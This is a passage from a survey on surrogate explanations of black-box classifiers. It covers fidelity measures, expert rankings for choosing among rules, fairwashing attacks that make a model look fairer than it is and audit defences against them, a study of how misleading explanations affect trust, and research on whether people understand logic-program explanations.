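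Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the same point with a numerical example. Let $x_1$ be drawn from a normal distribution, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. The black box outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, and the surrogate outputs 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$. They disagree on the input $(1,-1)$, but such inputs have probability zero, so the fidelity is exactly 1. In their interpretation, $x_2$ is a feature that a model should not use, such as race, and $x_1$ is one that users expect it to use.

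If the correlation is strong but not perfect, random testing may still miss the difference. When two rules disagree on a share $q$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random inputs include at least one such input is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 63%. Even if the sample contains exactly one, the wrong rule's measured fidelity is still 99.9%.

Separating inputs are easy to make for toy trains but can be hard to find for molecules. If no possible molecule has one property without the other, the choice between the two clauses does not affect any real prediction. If such molecules exist but the training data contained none, the network's predictions for them may be erratic, so testing several is safer.

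### Expert judgement between equally faithful rules

In their 2019 paper on deep relational machines, Srinivasan and colleagues used expert judgement to choose between rules that fit equally well. Deep relational machines are networks that can have thousands of relational features as inputs. To explain the network's prediction for one compound, they looked for a short conjunction of the compound's features that matched the network's predictions on training compounds differing from it in at most five features.

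Ties are almost inevitable with so few neighbours. In the data on whether compounds cause cancer, a compound had about three neighbours on average. One compound in the paper had 397 features with the value "true". Each neighbour would lack at most five of these, so three neighbours would all share at least $397 - 3 \times 5 = 382$ of them with the compound. If the network put all the neighbours in the same class as the compound, any one of those 382 features would on its own be a rule with perfect fidelity.

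To break such ties, the domain expert, R. D. King, ranked the relations in the background knowledge by their relevance. For the cancer data there were four levels:

1. atoms and bonds
2. functional groups and rings
3. known warning signs of carcinogenicity
4. results of genetic tests

The relevance of a rule is the interval from its lowest to its highest level. A rule with interval $[c,d]$ is at least as relevant as one with $[a,b]$ if $a \le c$ and $b \le d$. The program maximises fidelity first and uses relevance only to choose among the best rules.

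| Data | Fidelity | Average number of neighbours | Explanations affected by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 99% | 5 | 82% |
| Carcinogenesis | 99% | 3 | 77% |
| DssTox (toxicity) | 87% | 19 | 0% |
| Alzheimer's drugs, amine | 98% | 9 | 38% |
| Alzheimer's drugs, choline | 89% | 14 | 27% |
| Alzheimer's drugs, scop | 89% | 8 | 27% |
| Alzheimer's drugs, toxic | 94% | 12 | 24% |

Relevance affected the choice of explanation on six of the seven problems. It had no effect on DssTox because King had put all the relations there on one level. When neighbours could differ in up to ten features, fidelity on DssTox was 85%, which is worse than always giving the more common class in each neighbourhood. That would have matched the network at least 87% of the time.

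The program can also group a rule's features under new names. This never changes the rule's predictions, but it can raise the rule's relevance score. In one example, a rule with the interval $[1,4]$ became two groups with $[1,4]$ and $[4,4]$, which gave it a higher score. The two versions are logically equivalent, so the score depends partly on how a rule is written.

Bayes' rule makes it clear what such a preference can establish. For two rules $H_1$ and $H_2$ and the network's predictions $D$,

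$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If both rules fit the predictions equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the choice depends entirely on the expert's prior opinion. King ranked the relations by how much they matter to the chemistry, but the network may respond to others. The ranking will tend to favour the right rule if the network has learned sound chemistry, but if the network relies on an accident of the training data, the ranking will favour a chemically plausible rule and hide that reliance. This is a real possibility for the cancer data, where the network was only 68% accurate.

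Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether relevance changes the selected rule, but not whether it selects a better one. They report that King identified the correct class of one compound from its rule. A guess between the two classes would have been right half the time, and the result supports the rule as an account of the chemistry, not of the network. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that a causal explanation would require counterfactual queries, which run the black box on altered inputs. They planned to generate these inputs with another neural network.

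### Agreement in output and in feature importance

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement in output, from internal fidelity, which concerns whether the surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way. A common test of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and compares the rankings. One measure is Kendall's

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

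where $n$ is the number of features, $C$ the number of pairs that both models rank in the same order and $D$ the number that they rank in opposite orders.

One way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the inputs and count how many predictions change. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, shuffling $x_2$ changes about half of the black box's predictions and none of the surrogate's. Shuffling $x_1$ does the reverse. The two models rank the features in opposite order, so $\tau = -1$, although fidelity is 1. Shuffling reveals the difference because it creates inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

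Two models can also give properties the same importance but produce different outputs. Suppose one model accepts a car if it is short and closed, and another accepts it if it is short or closed. If each property occurs independently in half of all cars, both properties are equally important in both models. Yet the models give different outputs for every car with exactly one of the properties, which is half of all cars.

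Bonasera and Carrizosa measured both kinds of fidelity for the four-rule surrogates of random forests described in the previous section. Their F1 score compares the features a surrogate uses with the 5% of features most important in the forest.

| Method | Same class as the forest | Trees that share a condition with the surrogate | F1 for important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 89.3% | 35.5% | 0.55 |
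| RuleFit | 90.3% | 17.8% | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 94.6% | 6.4% | 0.57 |
| NodeHarvest | 82.1% | 11.2% | 0.15 |

SIRUS agrees with the forest most often but shares a condition with the fewest trees. The low overlap is partly due to rounding, because SIRUS takes its thresholds from a short list of cut points and a condition counts as shared only if the threshold is identical. On one data set, for example, SIRUS split a feature at 57.97 and RuleFit split it at 57.95. The integer program has an advantage on this measure because it favours rules whose conditions recur throughout the forest.

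RuleFit is better evidence that a surrogate can do well on one kind of fidelity and poorly on the other. It matches 90% of the forest's predictions but is poor at identifying the forest's most important features. The feature test is coarse, though, because the top 5% of features means at most two on ten of the 14 data sets.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates where decisions seriously affect people. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other surrogate misdescribes the black box for some inputs, and at 90% fidelity it disagrees with the black box on one prediction in ten. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start, and disputes the belief that such a model must be less accurate.

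The trains example strengthens this objection because even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can give the wrong reason. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. FOLD-R++ was about as accurate as boosted trees, but CRMs were less accurate than the graph neural network on the cancer-cell data.

In their 2018 preprint, Srinivasan and colleagues describe a similar dilemma. An exact logical copy of a network may be no easier to understand than the network, and an approximate one may not be faithful enough. They therefore give up the global surrogate and explain one prediction at a time. A rule then has to match the network on fewer inputs, which makes high fidelity easier to reach but also leaves more rules with equal fidelity.

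Requiring exact agreement on every input in the domain of interest, a standard that Vidal and Ferry distinguish from high measured fidelity, can still leave more than one clause. If the domain contains only trains whose short cars are closed and whose long cars are open, all three clauses about eastbound trains meet this standard.

Rudin's advice is also of little use to people who can't replace the black box. An auditor has to examine the model that a company uses, and a readable model trained on the true labels would not describe it. Scientists may want to know what a successful network has found in their data. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) treats surrogates as a way to find out, but it calls a surrogate "a model of a model" and argues that it has scientific value only after scientific or counterfactual validation. A separating input is a simple counterfactual test.

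Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends simple surrogates on philosophical grounds. Scientists learn from toy models, such as Boyle's law for gases or Schelling's model of segregation, even though these are extremely simple and do not represent their targets accurately. Páez argues that short rule lists and small decision trees can likewise help non-experts understand a complicated classifier as a whole, provided that its features are meaningful to them. Unlike a toy model in science, which represents part of the world, a surrogate represents another model, and that model usually captures correlations, not causes.

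This is a good answer to the complaint that an imperfect surrogate is useless. Boyle's law is inaccurate at high pressure but still helps people understand how gases behave. However, physicists know roughly where the law fails, and users of a surrogate need similar information about its errors. Páez also wants these models to support informed decisions and practical changes, and a rough picture may not be enough for that. If a lender's model depends on income but the surrogate uses a correlated feature, such as home ownership, an applicant could follow the explanation and still be refused.

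### Surrogates that look fairer than the black box

If many surrogates have similar fidelity, a company can choose the one that makes its model look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this systematically. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions,

$$\big|P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0)\big|,$$

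where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $s$ marks group membership, such as sex. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of fairness and brevity. From the resulting lists, the researchers kept those that were at most half as unfair as the black box, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

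| Data | Fidelity of surrogate | Unfairness of black box | Unfairness of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| ProPublica (reoffending) | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The black boxes were random forests. A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the income forest and the least important in its surrogate. On the reoffending data, race ranked fifth in the forest and thirteenth in the surrogate. Comparing feature importance would therefore have raised suspicion in both cases, but only an auditor with access to the black box could make that comparison.

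Such a surrogate can be very faithful because it can hide a disparity by changing few predictions. Suppose that a third of the people are women and that the black box predicts a high income for men 13 percentage points more often than for women. A surrogate could reduce the difference to 5.8 points by changing the prediction from low to high for 7.2% of the women. They make up 2.4% of all the people, so the surrogate's fidelity could be as high as 97.6%. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less fidelity falls when a surrogate hides the disparity. In this example, measuring fidelity separately for men and women would expose the change, since it would be 100% for men and 92.8% for women.

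Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested whether surrogates made to satisfy one group of complainants would fail on other people. They used four data sets, several kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. Their logistic regression surrogates were at least 50% less unfair than the black boxes and still had a fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit. Fidelity and unfairness were similar on people outside the original group in most cases, so a second test group would expose only some of the manipulated surrogates.

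The surrogates also agreed with other black boxes. One that matched a neural network on 95% of people matched three other models on 93% to 95%. But that surrogate concealed little unfairness, because its unfairness limit was 0.05 and the network's own unfairness was only about 0.06 by the same measure.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose reporting the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If some of these surrogates are much fairer than the black box, a surrogate's apparent fairness is poor evidence that the black box is fair. The range was wider for income than for reoffending, and the deception was also easier for income.

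An auditor who can query the black box can measure this kind of unfairness without a surrogate by comparing its predictions for the two groups. But the company might manipulate the answers or data it provides. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) suggests comparing the company's answers with a second source that is trusted but imperfect. The second source's errors are expected to cause some mismatches, so the auditor tests whether there are more mismatches than honest answers would produce. The test is more likely to detect manipulation if the company changes more answers or the second source is more accurate.

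*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) instead uses statistical tests to detect manipulated data samples. For images, these tests can compare either the raw data or a neural network's numerical descriptions of it. In one experiment, a sample escaped detection only when the company had optimised it against the same descriptions that the auditor used. The paper recommends testing both the raw data and the descriptions. These defences check whether someone has manipulated an audit's evidence, but they do not determine whether a rule gives the black box's actual reason.

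### Misleading rules and trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a misleading surrogate affects people's trust. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students considered race and gender the least acceptable, and previous time in jail and missed court dates the most relevant. The researchers then built a classifier from rules that used race and gender but neither of the two relevant features. They treated it as a black box and fitted three surrogates to it.

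Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with neither pair of features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with both pairs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with only the relevant pair | 98.2% | 88% |

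The percentages are imprecise because each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons confirmed that they judged the model mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the rules, even though they had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other features carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a bound on the fidelity that this costs. Let $L$ be the lowest disagreement with the black box that any surrogate can reach, and let $\varepsilon_R$ be the disagreement between the black box and the best complex model without the forbidden features. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of a readable surrogate of this second model. Then some surrogate without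 them disagrees with the original black box on at most

$$L + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

of inputs. If the three terms are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, a surrogate that never mentions race can still have a fidelity of 95.5%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani created the misleading rules by rewarding surrogates for including features that experts considered relevant. King's ranking of chemical relations works similarly, although its purpose was to make explanations more meaningful. Both methods favour rules that experts would like to see, so an expert's approval of those rules is weak evidence about the black box.

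Letting people ask their own questions seems to help. Six other students could explore different explanations of the same classifier, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the approach makes sense because asking about race brings out a feature that a single fixed explanation can omit.

### Whether people understand the clauses

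A faithful clause is useless to someone who cannot work out what it implies. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a readable model can still be incomprehensible, and they did not test how comprehensible their own explanations were. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite a study that measured understanding with three tasks: predicting a system's output from an explanation, checking whether an output is consistent with it, and judging whether a change to the input would change the output. The third task is closest to what a person needs to act on an explanation.

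In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested how well people understand logic programs. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can classify new cases after studying it briefly. The title comes from a standard Donald Michie proposed in the 1980s, which requires a learning program to teach people something that improves their performance beyond what they could learn from the data alone.

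In one experiment, comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained predicates with meaningless names. This matters for surrogates such as LogicXGNN's, whose rules use symbols like $p_{38}$ until grounding gives them a meaning. In another experiment, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples but could apply it correctly when they saw the definition an ILP program had learned.

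Explanations can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people to play simple two-player games, with or without explanations from a learned logic program. They proposed that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", which limits how much a person has to learn and how much mental work the rules take to apply. Compared with learning without explanations, explanations within these limits led to significantly better play and those outside them to significantly worse play, even though the program's rules were sound.

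In *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching* (2023), Ai, Langer and colleagues found that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. This gives some support to the explanation graphs of CRMs, which show simple clauses alongside the longer ones built from them, but nobody has tested the graphs in this way.

In all three studies, people learned rules for doing a task themselves, and none were asked to judge a surrogate of a black box. Understanding the rules better would not necessarily have protected the law students, since the rules that misled them were short and easy to follow.
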